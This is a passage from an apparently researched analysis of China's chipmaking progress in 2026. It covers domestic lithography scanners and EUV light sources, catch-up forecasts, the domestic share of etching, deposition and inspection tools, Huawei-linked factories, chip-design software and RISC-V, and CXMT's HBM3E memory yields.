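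Those people expected Aishengna to build about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. ASML expects to ship 130 immersion systems in 2026 and plans to raise its capacity by 30% in 2027, according to ChinaTechNews' *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026). If both companies meet their plans, Aishengna will build about an eighth as many machines as ASML in 2027. Late deliveries from suppliers held back production in 2026, and some critical parts still came from Japan.

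It is unclear where the machines are. The Information reported that SMIC, Hua Hong and the memory maker ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) were expected to receive them in 2026, but none of the three responded to Reuters. On 30 July, DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) said that Aishengna had already delivered its first five machines for testing in chip factories. Even if that is right, testing on a production line can take months.

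No one has published evidence of what the machines can print, and the 28nm label describes only what they are meant to do. Reuters' source said that they needed further testing and remained far from matching ASML's. Analysts at JP Morgan Chase said on 28 July that a few machines do not show that a company can provide the yield, overlay, throughput and reliability that high-volume production requires.

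These scanners could still help SMIC make 7nm-class chips before they can print the tightest layers, because every advanced chip also has coarser layers. If the domestic machines can print those reliably, SMIC can reserve its ASML machines for the tightest ones. The domestic machines would also be a fallback if Western governments further restricted the sale or servicing of foreign scanners.

### How to make EUV light

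Air and glass absorb 13.5 nm light, so an EUV scanner works in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. Its light comes from tin. In ASML's method, called laser-produced plasma, a nozzle shoots tiny droplets of molten tin through a chamber. One laser pulse flattens a droplet, and a stronger one turns it into a plasma at about 200,000°C. The heat strips several electrons from each tin atom, and the ions emit light around 13.5 nm. A curved mirror collects this light and directs it into the scanner. This happens 50,000 times a second.

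EUV mirrors consist of alternating films of molybdenum and silicon, and even a good one reflects only about 70% of the light. After eleven reflections, including one from the mask, only about 2% reaches the wafer. Each field needs a minimum dose of light, so a weak source makes the scanner slow. The mirrors must also be almost perfectly smooth, and Zeiss takes months to make them.

Chinese groups are working on other sources too:

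- **Discharge plasma.** A laser vaporises a little tin between two electrodes, and a strong electric current heats the vapour into plasma. TechPowerUp describes this as inherently more efficient than ASML's method, with no need for such powerful lasers. But the electrodes wear out and shed debris, and the rest of the industry chose laser-produced plasma for its scanners.
- **An accelerator.** Researchers at Tsinghua University want to store electrons in a ring and squeeze them into extremely short bunches, so that the electrons in each bunch radiate in step. This technique, steady-state microbunching, could supply much more power without any tin. The ring would measure 100 to 150 metres around, and in August 2026 Tom's Hardware still considered it an academic project. The Tsinghua group has reportedly received money for a test site in Xiong'an, near Beijing.

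### A 15-watt source and a prototype that fills a factory floor

Langdao Silex, founded in 2024 with roots in a Tsinghua plasma laboratory, showed a prototype EUV source that uses laser-produced plasma at a trade fair in Shanghai in autumn 2026. Langdao's product page lists an output of more than 15 watts and over 100 hours of continuous operation, but EconoTimes' *Langdao Displays EUV Light-Source Prototype in Shanghai* (2026) could not verify that the listed model was the one on display. The company claims 90% of the components are Chinese.

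HardverFokusz.hu's *Kínai EUV fényforrás prototípust mutattak be* (2026) notes that ASML was using 250-watt sources by 2018. At that power, ASML's scanner could expose about 125 wafers an hour. With a 15-watt source, each exposure would take almost 17 times as long. If the scanner spent all its time on exposure, output would fall to seven or eight wafers an hour. The real figure would be somewhat higher, because the scanner also spends time moving and measuring wafers, which a weaker source wouldn't slow, but it would still be far too low for a factory.

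Langdao's 1,000-watt drive laser converts just over 2% of its power into EUV light. ASML's drive laser is more than 20 times as powerful, which creates much more heat and tin debris to manage. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) identifies long-term stability as the other main obstacle, and 100 hours is only a little over four days. Staff at the fair expected the source to enter mass production in three to five years. Langdao is also developing a more powerful model, which it says has passed the proof-of-principle stage.

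A light source is also only one part of a scanner. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (December 2025) revealed the most complete Chinese machine known, a prototype in Shenzhen. The government runs the project, and Huawei coordinates the companies and institutes involved. Their team, which includes former ASML engineers, completed the machine in early 2025. It fills nearly an entire factory floor, whereas ASML's most advanced machines are about the size of a school bus. After failing to match ASML's size, the team made the machine many times larger to get more power.

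The Shenzhen prototype generates EUV light, but by December 2025 it had not made a working chip. Reuters' sources mainly blamed the optics, which still needed a lot of work even though a state institute in Changchun had managed to feed the light into the optical system. The team had also used parts from old ASML machines and export-restricted components from Nikon and Canon of Japan, so even a successful test would not show that China could produce the machine in quantity. The government wanted working chips from the prototype by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

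Some claims about Chinese EUV go well beyond this evidence. Chinese media reported in March 2025 that Huawei would begin trial production that year and mass production in 2026, but according to Tom's Hardware, no primary source ever confirmed this. *China Has Made Its Biggest Breakthrough Yet In Homegrown Chip Manufacturing* (Griessel, September 2026) correctly described Aishengna's machines as DUV, but the article's online summary wrongly named Aishengna, instead of ASML, as the only company able to make EUV machines.

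China may have other reasons to publicize its EUV progress. In *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026), Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, thinks China may be trying to persuade Washington that its export controls are pointless. Kim Hyung-joon of Seoul National University points to researchers' need to justify state funding. These explanations fit a trade-fair display better than the Shenzhen project, which the government kept secret.

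### How long the same stages took ASML

| Stage | ASML and its customers | China |
|---|---|---|
| First immersion DUV scanner in a customer's hands | 2004 | By September 2025, on trial at SMIC |
| Immersion scanner capable of 7nm-class chips | 2015 | Not shown |
| 7nm chips in commercial production with immersion scanners | 2018 | Only with ASML's scanners |
| First EUV prototype | 2001 | Early 2025 |
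| EUV demonstration machines | 2006–2008 | None known |
| Full EUV prototype scanner, the NXE:3100 | 2010 | None known |
| EUV scanner for volume production | 2017 | None known |
| Chips made with EUV on sale | 2019 | None |

Estimates of how long China would need to get from the Shenzhen prototype to commercial chips depend on which ASML machine the prototype is compared with. ASML told Reuters that it built its first working prototype in 2001 and took nearly two decades to get from there to commercial chips. AI Futures Project considers the Chinese machine closer to ASML's demonstration tools of 2006 to 2008, which came 12 to 14 years before the first 5nm chips made with EUV, in 2020.

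### When could China catch up?

| Forecast | Immersion DUV | EUV |
|---|---|---|
| Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, March 2026 | Fully domestic machines by 2030 | "Pre-commercial" machines by 2030 |
| UBS, reported September 2026 | High-volume production in two to five years | No viable machine within a decade |
| AI Futures Project, June 2026 | 7nm-capable machines in large-scale use between 2032 and 2038 | 5nm-capable machines in large-scale use between 2037 and 2044 |

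The forecasts disagree partly because they refer to different milestones. "Pre-commercial" could describe every EUV machine that ASML built from 2006 until 2019, so Patel's 2030 forecast could be right even if Chinese factories still had no usable EUV scanner in 2037. The Shenzhen project's target of 2028 or 2030 is also for working chips from a prototype, not factory production.

The Swiss bank UBS judged from patents for light sources and lasers that China is about where ASML was in 2004, some 15 years before ASML mass-produced EUV systems, according to TNW's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML's top tool this decade*. Patents are a rough guide, since they show what engineers are working on but not whether a machine runs reliably.

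AI Futures Project forecasts China's progress by adding ASML's development times to Chinese starting dates. For example, ASML and TSMC took 11 years to get from the immersion machines of 2007 to commercial 7nm production. Adding 11 years to Yuliangsheng's 2025 prototype puts commercial 7nm production on Chinese machines in 2036. This method relies on one company's history, and part of those 11 years may reflect the pace of the whole industry. Nobody was ready to make 7nm chips in 2007, whereas China already has a 7nm-class process that could use the machines.

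This forecast concerns 7nm-capable machines in large-scale use, so the July production reports of five machines meant for 28nm do not refute it, although ChinaTechNews presented them as an embarrassment for the forecast. The reports do suggest that China is ahead of the 2027 production date that AI Futures Project had taken from earlier reporting.

There are good reasons to expect China to develop lithography machines faster than ASML did. It knows which approach worked, so it can skip dead ends such as generating EUV light from xenon, which ASML tried before tin. It can take apart the ASML scanners it owns, and its suppliers don't need to wait for a business case because the state is paying. Software is a large part of a scanner, and an EUV machine has millions of lines of code, which AI coding agents can already help write.

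China's weak supplier base is the main reason to expect slow progress. ASML could rely on some 5,100 suppliers, including Zeiss for optics and Trumpf for lasers, which were both world leaders before EUV. Many of their Chinese equivalents grew out of university and state research and have little experience of commercial production. Chinese companies make less than 1% of the photoresist for 248 nm and 193 nm scanners and have barely begun work on EUV resists. A chipmaker using a Chinese scanner that needs Japanese resist would still be exposed to export controls.

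In an article in the Chinese journal Science & Technology Review, Chinese chip executives and academics proposed fairly cautious goals for the five-year plan that runs to 2030: a secure domestic supply chain at 28nm, stable production at 14nm, and trial operation of a fully domestic 7nm line. On that schedule, large-scale 7nm production on Chinese scanners would begin in the early 2030s at the earliest. The clearest sign of progress would be repeat orders from SMIC or CXMT, because those chipmakers would already have tested the scanners on their own wafers.

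## Which other chipmaking tools and design software can China supply?

Chinese companies make machines for almost every factory step except advanced lithography. They took 23.2% of the country's chip-equipment market in 2025, up from 8% in 2021, according to Yole Group's market-research summary *China’s semiconductor equipment localization enters a new growth phase*. They do well in etching and deposition but poorly in ion implantation and inspection. Chinese design software covers many separate tasks, but designers of the most advanced chips still depend on American programs.

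The market shares below come from Yole Group's *Mainland China Semiconductor Equipment Industry 2026*. The last column combines company claims with trade reports.

| Step | Domestic share in China, 2025 | Most advanced use reported |
|---|---|---|
| Etching | Over 30% | "5nm and beyond", according to AMEC |
| Deposition | Over 30% | 3D flash memory |
| Cleaning | Over 30%, counted with etching | 28nm logic |
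| Ion implantation | About 12% | 28nm logic |
| Inspection and measurement | About 12% | 22nm in production, 14nm in development |
| Lithography | Under 5% | 28nm-class scanner on trial |

### Etching

Advanced factories mostly use dry etching. The machine holds the wafer in a vacuum chamber and uses radio waves to turn a thin gas into plasma. Reactive atoms combine with the exposed material to form a gas, which pumps remove. A voltage also pulls ions straight down onto the wafer, so they can cut deep, narrow trenches. SMIC's multipatterning relies heavily on dry etching.

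The main Chinese suppliers are Advanced Micro-Fabrication Equipment (AMEC) of Shanghai and Naura of Beijing. Each had about 5% of world sales of dry etching tools in 2024, while American companies had 59%, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. AMEC had more than 8,800 process chambers on over 220 production lines by the end of June 2026, its chairman Yin Zhiyao said in China Daily's *AMEC targets global expansion, eyes 60% coverage of high-end semiconductor equipment* (2026).

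Much of AMEC's experience comes from memory chips, whose makers stack storage cells in layers and then etch deep holes through the stack. In September 2026 AMEC launched a machine to etch holes 70 to 90 times as deep as they are wide, according to TrendForce's *China's Chip Tool Push* (2026). At 90 times, a hole 100 nm wide is 9,000 nm deep.

AMEC's position in advanced logic is harder to judge. A factory qualifies a machine for a particular step, usually after months of trial wafers, so a "5nm etching tool" may handle only one step of a 5nm process. Bits&Chips reports that TSMC has begun to validate AMEC's 5nm tool. But *Innovation under Pressure* (2026), an American Affairs essay that criticises the export controls and draws partly on unnamed industry sources, mentions 2025 reports that TSMC had stopped using Chinese tools in its 2nm factories.

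Chinese etching machines still need foreign parts. The clearest bottleneck is the radio-frequency power supply, which creates and controls the plasma. By August 2026, imported ones could take up to 24 months to arrive, according to TrendForce's *Chip Equipment Crunch Reportedly Pushes Lead Times to 24 Months* (2026). Li (2026) reported in *China's chip equipment makers ride record AI orders into 2027* that toolmakers have record orders stretching into 2027, but that late components could delay their revenue. Other parts are easier to get. Patel and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that export controls did not stop the Swiss company VAT, a leading maker of vacuum valves, from supplying China.

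### Deposition and heat treatment

There are several ways to deposit a film:

- **Physical vapour deposition** knocks atoms off a piece of metal and lets them settle on the wafer. Naura's share of world sales rose from 1% in 2019 to 10% in 2024, CSET found.
- **Chemical vapour deposition** makes gases react on the wafer's surface, often with the help of a plasma. Chinese companies had 7% of world sales in 2024. Piotech, based in Shenyang, is the specialist. It has doubled its share of plasma-assisted machines on the 3D flash lines of Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC) to 30%, TrendForce reported.
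- **Atomic layer deposition** lets in two gases in turn. Each reaction stops once it has covered the surface, so the film grows by about one layer of atoms at a time. Chinese companies had less than 1% of world sales in 2024.

That last gap matters for SMIC because self-aligned patterning needs a film of exactly the same thickness on every wall, and atomic layer deposition is the best way to make one. AMEC launched an atomic layer deposition machine in September 2026, but it is designed for molybdenum wiring in flash memory.

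Furnaces are an easier market. They heat silicon in oxygen to grow a layer of oxide, or heat it to drive impurities deeper. According to Bits&Chips, Naura supplies over 60% of the equipment for these steps on SMIC's 28nm lines. Plasma-assisted deposition needs the same kind of imported power supply as etching.

### Cleaning, polishing and ion implantation

Cleaning machines rinse off particles, leftover resist and etching residue between steps. The best-known supplier, ACM Research, has an American parent company but does most of its business through a subsidiary in Shanghai. Hua Hong has ordered ACM's single-wafer cleaners for 28nm lines, where the machines are in use more than 90% of the time, according to TrendForce. Cleaning machines need pumps and valves that shed no particles, and Japanese and American companies lead in making these parts.

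Polishing is also easier for newcomers to enter because the machines are relatively simple. CSET found that Chinese companies, mainly Hwatsing of Tianjin, increased their share of world sales from 1.5% in 2022 to almost 11% in 2023.

Ion implanters resemble small particle accelerators. They ionise an impurity such as boron, select the right ions with a magnet and fire them into the silicon at a controlled energy, which determines how deep they go. The beam has to deliver the same dose across the whole wafer without contaminating it with metal. The state-owned group CETC announced in 2021 that its implanters covered processes down to 28nm. Implanters need cryogenic pumps to keep air out of the beam's path, and the main suppliers of these pumps worldwide are Edwards of Britain and Sumitomo Heavy Industries of Japan.

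### Why measurement lags etching

Inspection machines detect defects, while metrology machines measure line widths, film thicknesses and alignment. *China's Chip Tool Push* reports that Chinese companies supply a smaller share of these machines in China than of any other type of chipmaking tool except lithography. One important type, the critical-dimension scanning electron microscope (CD-SEM), measures line widths with an electron beam. The article also reports that Wellrun Microelectronics has a CD-SEM for 22nm volume production and another for 14nm development.

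Engineers can correct for a small error in an etching machine if they can measure it, but a measuring machine has to be more accurate than the process it checks. A common rule is that its error should be no more than a tenth of the tolerance. If a 20 nm line may vary by 2 nm, the measurement must be repeatable to 0.2 nm, which is less than the distance between neighbouring silicon atoms.

Experience also counts for more in inspection. The software flags thousands of odd spots, most of them harmless, and engineers improve it with images of defects from real production. KLA, the American market leader, has decades of these images from the world's best factories. Chinese rivals have few advanced factories to learn from. A factory also takes a big risk by trying a Chinese machine, because a bad one may miss a fault for weeks before final tests reveal it.

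TrendForce's *China Semicon Equipment* (2026) says the critical barrier for Chinese toolmakers at advanced nodes generally is the lack of close feedback from factories. They do get such feedback in memory chips. American export controls removed American suppliers from YMTC's production lines in 2022, and AMEC and Naura took over much of the work. This helped Chinese etching and deposition tools most, because making 3D flash requires so much of both processes.

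Inspection tools also need some of the parts that are a problem for lithography, including precise optics and stages. Optical inspection tools often detect faint scattered light with photomultiplier tubes, and Japan's Hamamatsu makes most of the world's supply.

### How to read a localisation rate

A localisation rate is the domestic share of some total, and the choice of total can change it a lot. The Chinese research firm JW Insights puts the 2025 rate for chipmaking equipment at 23% by sales and 35% by installation. The Korean newspaper article *中 반도체 공장, 장비 3대 중 1대 '메이드 인 차이나'* (이, 2026) explains that the first figure is the Chinese share of chipmakers' spending on new equipment that year, and the second is the Chinese share of the machines in their factories.

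The sales figure is lower because Chinese machines are cheaper on average. If both figures cover the same machines, the average Chinese machine costs about 55% as much as the average foreign one. Much of the difference arises because Chinese companies sell many inexpensive cleaning machines, while nearly all immersion scanners, which cost tens of millions of dollars each, are foreign.

The 35% figure probably covers only machines that Chinese factories installed during 2025, not older ones. It was 25% a year earlier, according to Wang (2026), in *Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs*. Such a jump in the share of all machines is hardly possible, because even if half of the new machines were Chinese, the total number would have to grow by two-thirds in one year. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*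 calls the 35% a share of the market, which makes it easy to confuse with the 23%.

Estimates for individual tool categories also differ. TrendForce, citing the Taiwanese outlet Anue, puts the domestic share at 25% for metrology and 18% for lithography, far above Yole Group's figures. The lithography figure may include simpler machines used for packaging and for making older chips. All the estimates count a Chinese machine as fully domestic, even if its power supply is imported.

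None of these rates applies to advanced chips alone. SMIC does not publish a rate for its 7nm-class lines, but the domestic share there is probably lower. China's target of 70% by 2027 covers only mature processes, according to TrendForce (2026). American Affairs reports that officials expect new factories to buy half their tools from Chinese suppliers but make more exceptions for advanced factories.

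Even a determined buyer such as YMTC is far from replacing all its foreign tools. American Affairs reported early in 2026 that YMTC's third factory would use only domestic equipment. In November, however, *China's YMTC targets 70% domestic chipmaking tools* (Li, 2026) gave a target of 70% and noted that advanced flash memory still depended on foreign tools.

Growth has not made the toolmakers much more profitable. Hsiao (2026) found in *China's chip-tool makers are winning share and paying for it in margins* that nine of ten listed companies increased their revenue by 13.9% to 49.1% in the first half of 2026, but most did not improve their gross margins. Too many of them sell the same thing. Wang Zhiyue, head of their industry association's secretariat, said that dozens of companies make key tools for every process with no major differences between them, according to Yicai Global's *China’s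 Chipmaking Equipment Industry Faces Shake-Out After Players Multiply, Insiders Say* (2026). The big suppliers have done best. Ma (2026) reported in *China narrows semiconductor gap* that Naura rose from eighth in the world by sales in 2022 to fifth in 2025, though the ranking relies partly on estimates.

### Huawei's toolmakers and factories

Huawei openly owns small stakes in many suppliers. Its investment arms have backed more than 60 semiconductor companies, according to TrendForce's *Huawei-Related Firms Spur China’s Chip Buildout Across Materials, Photoresist, and EDA* (2025). Huawei holds 2% of HHCK, which makes packaging materials, and 4% of Vertilite, which makes optical chips. Stakes this small do not give Huawei control, though its orders may matter more to these companies than its shareholdings.

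The more important companies belong, at least on paper, to local governments.

| Company | Business | Owner or main backer | Reported link to Huawei |
|---|---|---|---|
| SiCarrier | Chipmaking tools, Shenzhen | Shenzhen government | Insiders trace it to a Huawei unit |
| PXW | Logic foundry, Shenzhen | Shenzhen government | Tests SiCarrier's tools and draws on former Huawei engineers |
| SwaySure | Memory, Shenzhen | Shenzhen government | Reported partner in a planned DRAM factory |
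| Pensun | Foundry, Shenzhen | Shenzhen government | Trade press counts it as a Huawei "shadow fab" |
| SiEn | Foundry, Qingdao | Local state investors | Trade press includes it in Huawei's network |

SiCarrier, founded in 2021, is central to the toolmaking effort. Its main investor is a Shenzhen state fund that also backs PXW and SwaySure, according to Tom's Hardware. At a trade fair in March 2025, SiCarrier showed 30 machines that covered most of the factory process, but two people with knowledge of the company said most were still in development, according to Verdict. SiCarrier had already sold some of its metrology and inspection tools to leading Chinese factories, according to TechInsights' *China Analysis* (2025).

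Chinese media reported, according to TrendForce (2025), that SiCarrier had orders worth over 10 billion yuan (about $1.4 billion) by September 2025, including some from SMIC and Hua Hong. American Affairs describes SiCarrier's revenue and customer base as unverified, and AMEC as still ahead in advanced etching. SiCarrier also co-owns Yuliangsheng, which makes lithography scanners.

Satellite images show three large plants in Guanlan, a district of Shenzhen, under construction since 2022. The Financial Times, citing people close to the manufacturers and visits to the site, concluded that Huawei runs one and that SiCarrier and SwaySure run the other two, according to heise online's *Huawei is now apparently also a chip manufacturer*. The images confirm the construction, but the claim about who runs the plants relies on the unnamed sources.

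Claims about the wider Huawei network are less certain. In May 2025, DIGITIMES listed companies in Shenzhen, Dongguan, Qingdao and Fujian as parts of it and said it could have as many as 20 sites, including research centres. TechRadar's *Leaving Apple, Intel, and Nvidia in the dust* reports claims of 11 factories behind state-owned fronts, a network that Huawei denies exists. Patel and colleagues believe Huawei owns and operates the factories built for it. They estimate it spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking tools in 2024, up from almost nothing in 2022, which would make it the world's fourth-largest buyer.

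The evidence supports close cooperation with Huawei better than ownership by Huawei. Shenzhen funds the companies, while Huawei appears to contribute engineers, chip designs and the prospect of large orders. This arrangement also has a legal advantage, because the suspended Affiliates Rule depends on ownership and so would not reach a new factory that Shenzhen owned and Huawei ran. BIS would have to list the factory by name, as it has done with PXW, SwaySure and SiCarrier.

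These factories' output is unclear. In early 2026, American Affairs expected PXW to start with a 14nm line and add limited 7nm capacity late in the year. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) reported in May that two dedicated plants could eventually exceed the output of SMIC's comparable lines, though it wasn't clear who owned them. SMIC still makes Huawei's Kirin 9030 and Ascend 950. A teardown that traced a commercial chip to one of the new plants would be much better evidence of progress than more satellite images.

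### What Chinese design software can do

Designers use dozens of EDA programs before a chip goes to the factory. They first simulate their code to find logical errors. Synthesis software then turns the code into a list of logic gates, and place-and-route software arranges the gates and draws the wires between them. Other programs calculate the wires' resistance and capacitance, find signals that arrive too late, and check every shape against the foundry's rules. For SMIC's densest layers, the software must also plan the separate masks and cuts that multipatterning requires.

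Chip design software is developed in close cooperation with manufacturers. A foundry gives software companies its design rules and transistor models while it is still developing a process, and they use test chips to correct errors together. Synopsys and Cadence do this with TSMC years before a new node enters production. Chinese software companies get most of their experience with Chinese foundries, whose processes are older.

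Empyrean, in Beijing, is the largest Chinese supplier of chip design software. It is strongest in software for display panels and for analogue circuits, which handle continuous signals such as sound or radio and have far fewer transistors than a processor. When it went public in 2022, its circuit simulator supported 5nm processes, but the rest of its analogue design tools supported only 28nm. It is weaker still in software for digital chips, especially the synthesis and place-and-route programs that handle billions of transistors. A supplier can therefore have a 5nm tool without being able to take a 5nm AI accelerator from code to finished layout.

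Huawei has had to find alternatives to American chip-design software since 2019, when its American suppliers cut it off from updates. In March 2023 its rotating chairman, Xu Zhijun, said that Huawei and Chinese partners had developed tools for designs at 14nm and above. At a Huawei event in Beijing in November 2026, the company presented a chain of Chinese programs it had tested on a real chip project. Phlexing's chairman, He Qing, called it the industry's first successful integration of a domestic tool chain, according to TechNode's *Huawei connects Chinese chip-design tools in real-world project* (2026). Phlexing's programs calculate wire resistance and capacitance and check whether power reaches every part of the chip reliably.

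Making the programs work together is progress, because errors often arise when data passes from one program to the next. But He's company supplied only part of the chain, and TechNode doesn't report the chip's process node. Earlier, in October 2025, a SiCarrier subsidiary called Qiyunfang caused great excitement by presenting two design programs, but American Affairs says the software was for circuit boards and filled no important gap.

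### The software ban of 2025

The United States already required licences for software to design gate-all-around transistors, which have the gate on all four sides of the channel and replace FinFETs at the newest nodes. On 23 May 2025 BIS broadened the controls and began telling the big suppliers of electronic design automation (EDA) software that they needed licences for sales to China. Synopsys stopped sales and services there and withdrew its financial forecasts. BIS lifted the May restrictions on 2 July, after trade talks in which the United States sought more rare earths from China.

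The forty-day ban was too short to test whether China could manage without American software, because installed programs generally keep working until their licences expire and designing an advanced chip takes a year or more. It did show how quickly Washington could stop updates and technical support, which designers need whenever a foundry changes its rules. It also showed how much the suppliers could lose, since China had provided about 16% of Synopsys's annual revenue and 12% of Cadence's. Chinese designers learned mainly that their access could depend on trade talks unrelated to their own conduct, which gave them a reason to try domestic programs even where these were worse.

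### What RISC-V offers

An instruction set is the list of basic commands that a processor can carry out, such as adding two numbers or fetching one from memory. Software built for one instruction set does not run directly on processors that use another. Intel and AMD control x86, used in most PCs and servers, and the British company Arm licenses the instruction set used in nearly all phones. RISC-V, which began at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2010, is free for anyone to use. The association that maintains it moved its legal home to Switzerland in 2020, partly to reassure members worried about American trade restrictions.

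Chinese companies value the independence that RISC-V offers. In 2022 the Financial Times reported that Arm could not sell Alibaba its most powerful server designs because Arm did not expect Britain and the United States to approve export licences. Alibaba has developed its own RISC-V processors, called XuanTie, and the Chinese Academy of Sciences publishes a high-performance design called XiangShan. Reuters reported in March 2025 that Beijing was preparing guidance to encourage the use of RISC-V across the country.

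RISC-V specifies only the instructions a processor carries out. Engineers still need EDA software to design a fast processor that uses them, and a foundry to make it. A RISC-V processor made on SMIC's N+3 process has the same transistor density and defect rate as an Arm processor of the same size, and one made at TSMC falls under the same export rules. RISC-V also matters less for AI accelerators than for general-purpose processors. The small control processors inside an accelerator can use RISC-V, but the matrix units do most of the computation, and they need their own software to compete with CUDA.

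## How close is China to making the memory that AI chips need?

CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, began volume production of HBM3E in November 2026, according to Morgan Stanley. SK Hynix did so in March 2024. Estimates of CXMT's yield range from 20% to 40%, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix. CXMT uses less than a tenth of its factory capacity for HBM. In ordinary DRAM, the kind in phones and PCs, it is already the world's fourth-largest supplier.

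### How DRAM becomes HBM

A DRAM cell stores one bit as electric charge in a tiny capacitor, and a transistor connects the capacitor to the wiring. The charge leaks, so the chip has to rewrite every cell many times a second. The industry calls its recent DRAM processes 1x, 1y, 1z, 1a, 1b and 1c, from oldest to newest.

HBM uses the same kind of cell but has far more data connections. An HBM3E stack has 1,024 of them, each carrying up to 9.6 gigabits a second, which gives 1,024 × 9.6 ÷ 8, or about 1,229 gigabytes a second. A DDR5 memory module in a PC has only 64. Patel, Xie and Bennett (2025), in *Scaling the Memory Wall*, describe the extra manufacturing steps:

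1. The factory etches narrow holes into the silicon of each DRAM die and fills them with metal. These vertical connections are through-silicon vias (TSVs).
2. It attaches the wafer to a carrier and grinds down the back until the TSVs show. It also adds tiny metal bumps to both sides.
3. After testing and cutting, a bonding machine stacks 8 or 12 DRAM dies on a base die, a logic chip that passes data between the stack and the processor. The TSVs are about 40 micrometres apart, so the machine has to place each die to within a few micrometres.
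4. A filler between the dies holds the stack together and carries heat away. SK Hynix melts all the bumps in a stack at once and then adds resin. Samsung and Micron use a film and bond each layer separately, which takes longer.

TSVs take up a lot of space. SK Hynix's HBM3 dies store 0.16 gigabits per square millimetre, compared with 0.296 for one of its DDR4 dies. Height is also limited, because the stack has to be level with the processor beside it. An HBM3E stack can be up to 720 micrometres tall, so 12 DRAM dies and a base die have about 55 micrometres each, including the gaps between them. Dies this thin warp and crack easily.

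### How small losses add up

One bad layer can ruin a whole stack. If each layer succeeds 97% of the time, the yield is 0.97⁸, or 78%, for an 8-high stack and 0.97¹², or 69%, for a 12-high one. At 99% per layer, the yields are 92% and 89%. A failure in the last layer wastes all the good dies below it.

These losses add to those from dies that fail before stacking. *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, June 2026) estimated that 35% of CXMT's dies for 8-high HBM3 worked and that 70% of its stacks survived assembly, for an overall yield of about 25%. If bonding caused all the assembly losses, each layer bonded successfully about 96% of the time. At that rate, only 59% of 12-high stacks would survive, and the overall yield would be about 20%. Wang, Xie and Patel call stacking the major obstacle, but by their estimates 65% of dies fail, compared with 30% of stacks.

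### The HBM generations

The bandwidths below are typical figures for one stack, and the dates refer to the first volume production by a leading company.

| Generation | Gigabytes per second | Leaders | CXMT |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | 128 | 2015 | None known |
| HBM2 | 256 | 2016 | 2025 (analysts' forecast) |
| HBM2E | 460 | 2020 | None known |
| HBM3 | 819 | 2022 | Still unstable in June 2026 |
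| HBM3E | about 1,200 | 2024 | November 2026 (Morgan Stanley) |
| HBM4 | 2,000 or more | 2026 | None known |

The leading memory makers are already preparing the next generation. In July 2026, *Samsung's HBM4E yield tops 70%, sharpening AI memory race* (Chen, 2026) reported that the yield of Samsung's HBM4E had passed 70% in internal tests.

### How CXMT learned to make DRAM

Zhu Yiming, the founder of the Chinese chip designer GigaDevice, started CXMT in 2016 with the city government of Hefei. The city's investment companies provided 14.4 billion of the first 18 billion yuan. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron dominated DRAM and held decades of patents, so CXMT built on the work of Qimonda, a German DRAM maker that had gone bankrupt in 2009. CXMT's leaders have said they obtained about 2.8 terabytes of Qimonda's technical documents. In 2019 CXMT also licensed many of Qimonda's patents from the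 company that then owned them.

Qimonda's most useful technology was the buried wordline, which puts the transistor's gate in a trench instead of on the surface. This cuts the area of a cell by a quarter and reduces leakage. CXMT started from a 46nm-class version and shrank it over several generations. It also hired a former Qimonda vice-president, Karl-Heinz Kuesters, and many engineers from South Korea and Taiwan. Korean prosecutors have charged former Samsung employees with leaking technology to CXMT.

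CXMT began making DDR4 in 2019. It has since put four generations of its process into mass production and moved on to DDR5 and LPDDR5X, a low-power memory for phones, according to Liao's *CXMT IPO*. Wang and colleagues expected most of its 2026 output to use the fourth generation, G4, which is comparable to the 1z process that the leading memory makers introduced in 2019. The next generation, G5, is comparable to their 1a process from 2021. Micron made 1a without EUV, so CXMT can make G5 without it. The investment research firm Morningstar expects progress to become increasingly difficult after one more generation, as the leaders rely more on EUV.

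CXMT made its first annual profit in 2025 and listed its shares in Shanghai on 27 July 2026. It raised 57.9 billion yuan ($8.6 billion), and the shares closed 466% above the offer price, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese memory maker CXMT posts blistering 466% leap in Shanghai IPO* (2026). The prospectus lists 29.5 billion yuan of investment projects, none specifically for HBM. This is only weak evidence of CXMT's plans, because the company could easily pay for HBM from its profits, which were $4.8 billion after tax in the first quarter of 2026, more than the cost of all the listed projects.

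### From samples to production

HBM3 took CXMT longer than the company had hoped. Mujtaba reported a delay to the second half of 2026 in *China's Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock*. In June, Wang and colleagues thought CXMT might skip HBM3 and focus on HBM3E because customers would want a more competitive product in 2027.

At the end of August, The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that CXMT was making HBM3E in small quantities. This was risk production, in which a company starts making a product before it finishes qualifying the process. Alibaba's chip designer T-Head and the accelerator company Cambricon were already testing the memory, according to Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory*.

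On 28 October, two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that 20% to 30% of CXMT's HBM3E worked. One of them said that in tests it performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3 than SK Hynix's HBM3E. Popa (2026) wrote in *CXMT to start AI memory production* that CXMT had sent customers a standard version and another meant to improve yields, and that the product would probably cost more than comparable foreign memory.

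In early December, Morgan Stanley estimated CXMT's HBM3E yield at about 40%, while Nomura estimated it at about 25% after final testing (장, 2026, *中 메모리 추격 빨라졌다…CXMT, 예상 깨고 HBM3E 수율 40%*). The two estimates could be compatible if Morgan Stanley's leaves out losses in the final test. CXMT has not confirmed either.

Even a 25% yield would not be a bad start, since Samsung and SK Hynix reportedly had yields of only 10% to 20% when they began making HBM3E in 2024, though neither company publishes such figures. CXMT aims for 50% to 70% by the second quarter of 2027, according to Morgan Stanley's report, as summarised in *長鑫HBM傳量產 良率4成優於預期* (林, 2026).

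CXMT's HBM3E is nominally one generation behind the HBM4 that the leaders are mass-producing. If it really performs like HBM3, the gap is two generations, which is also Epoch AI's estimate for Chinese HBM.

### Which controls matter most

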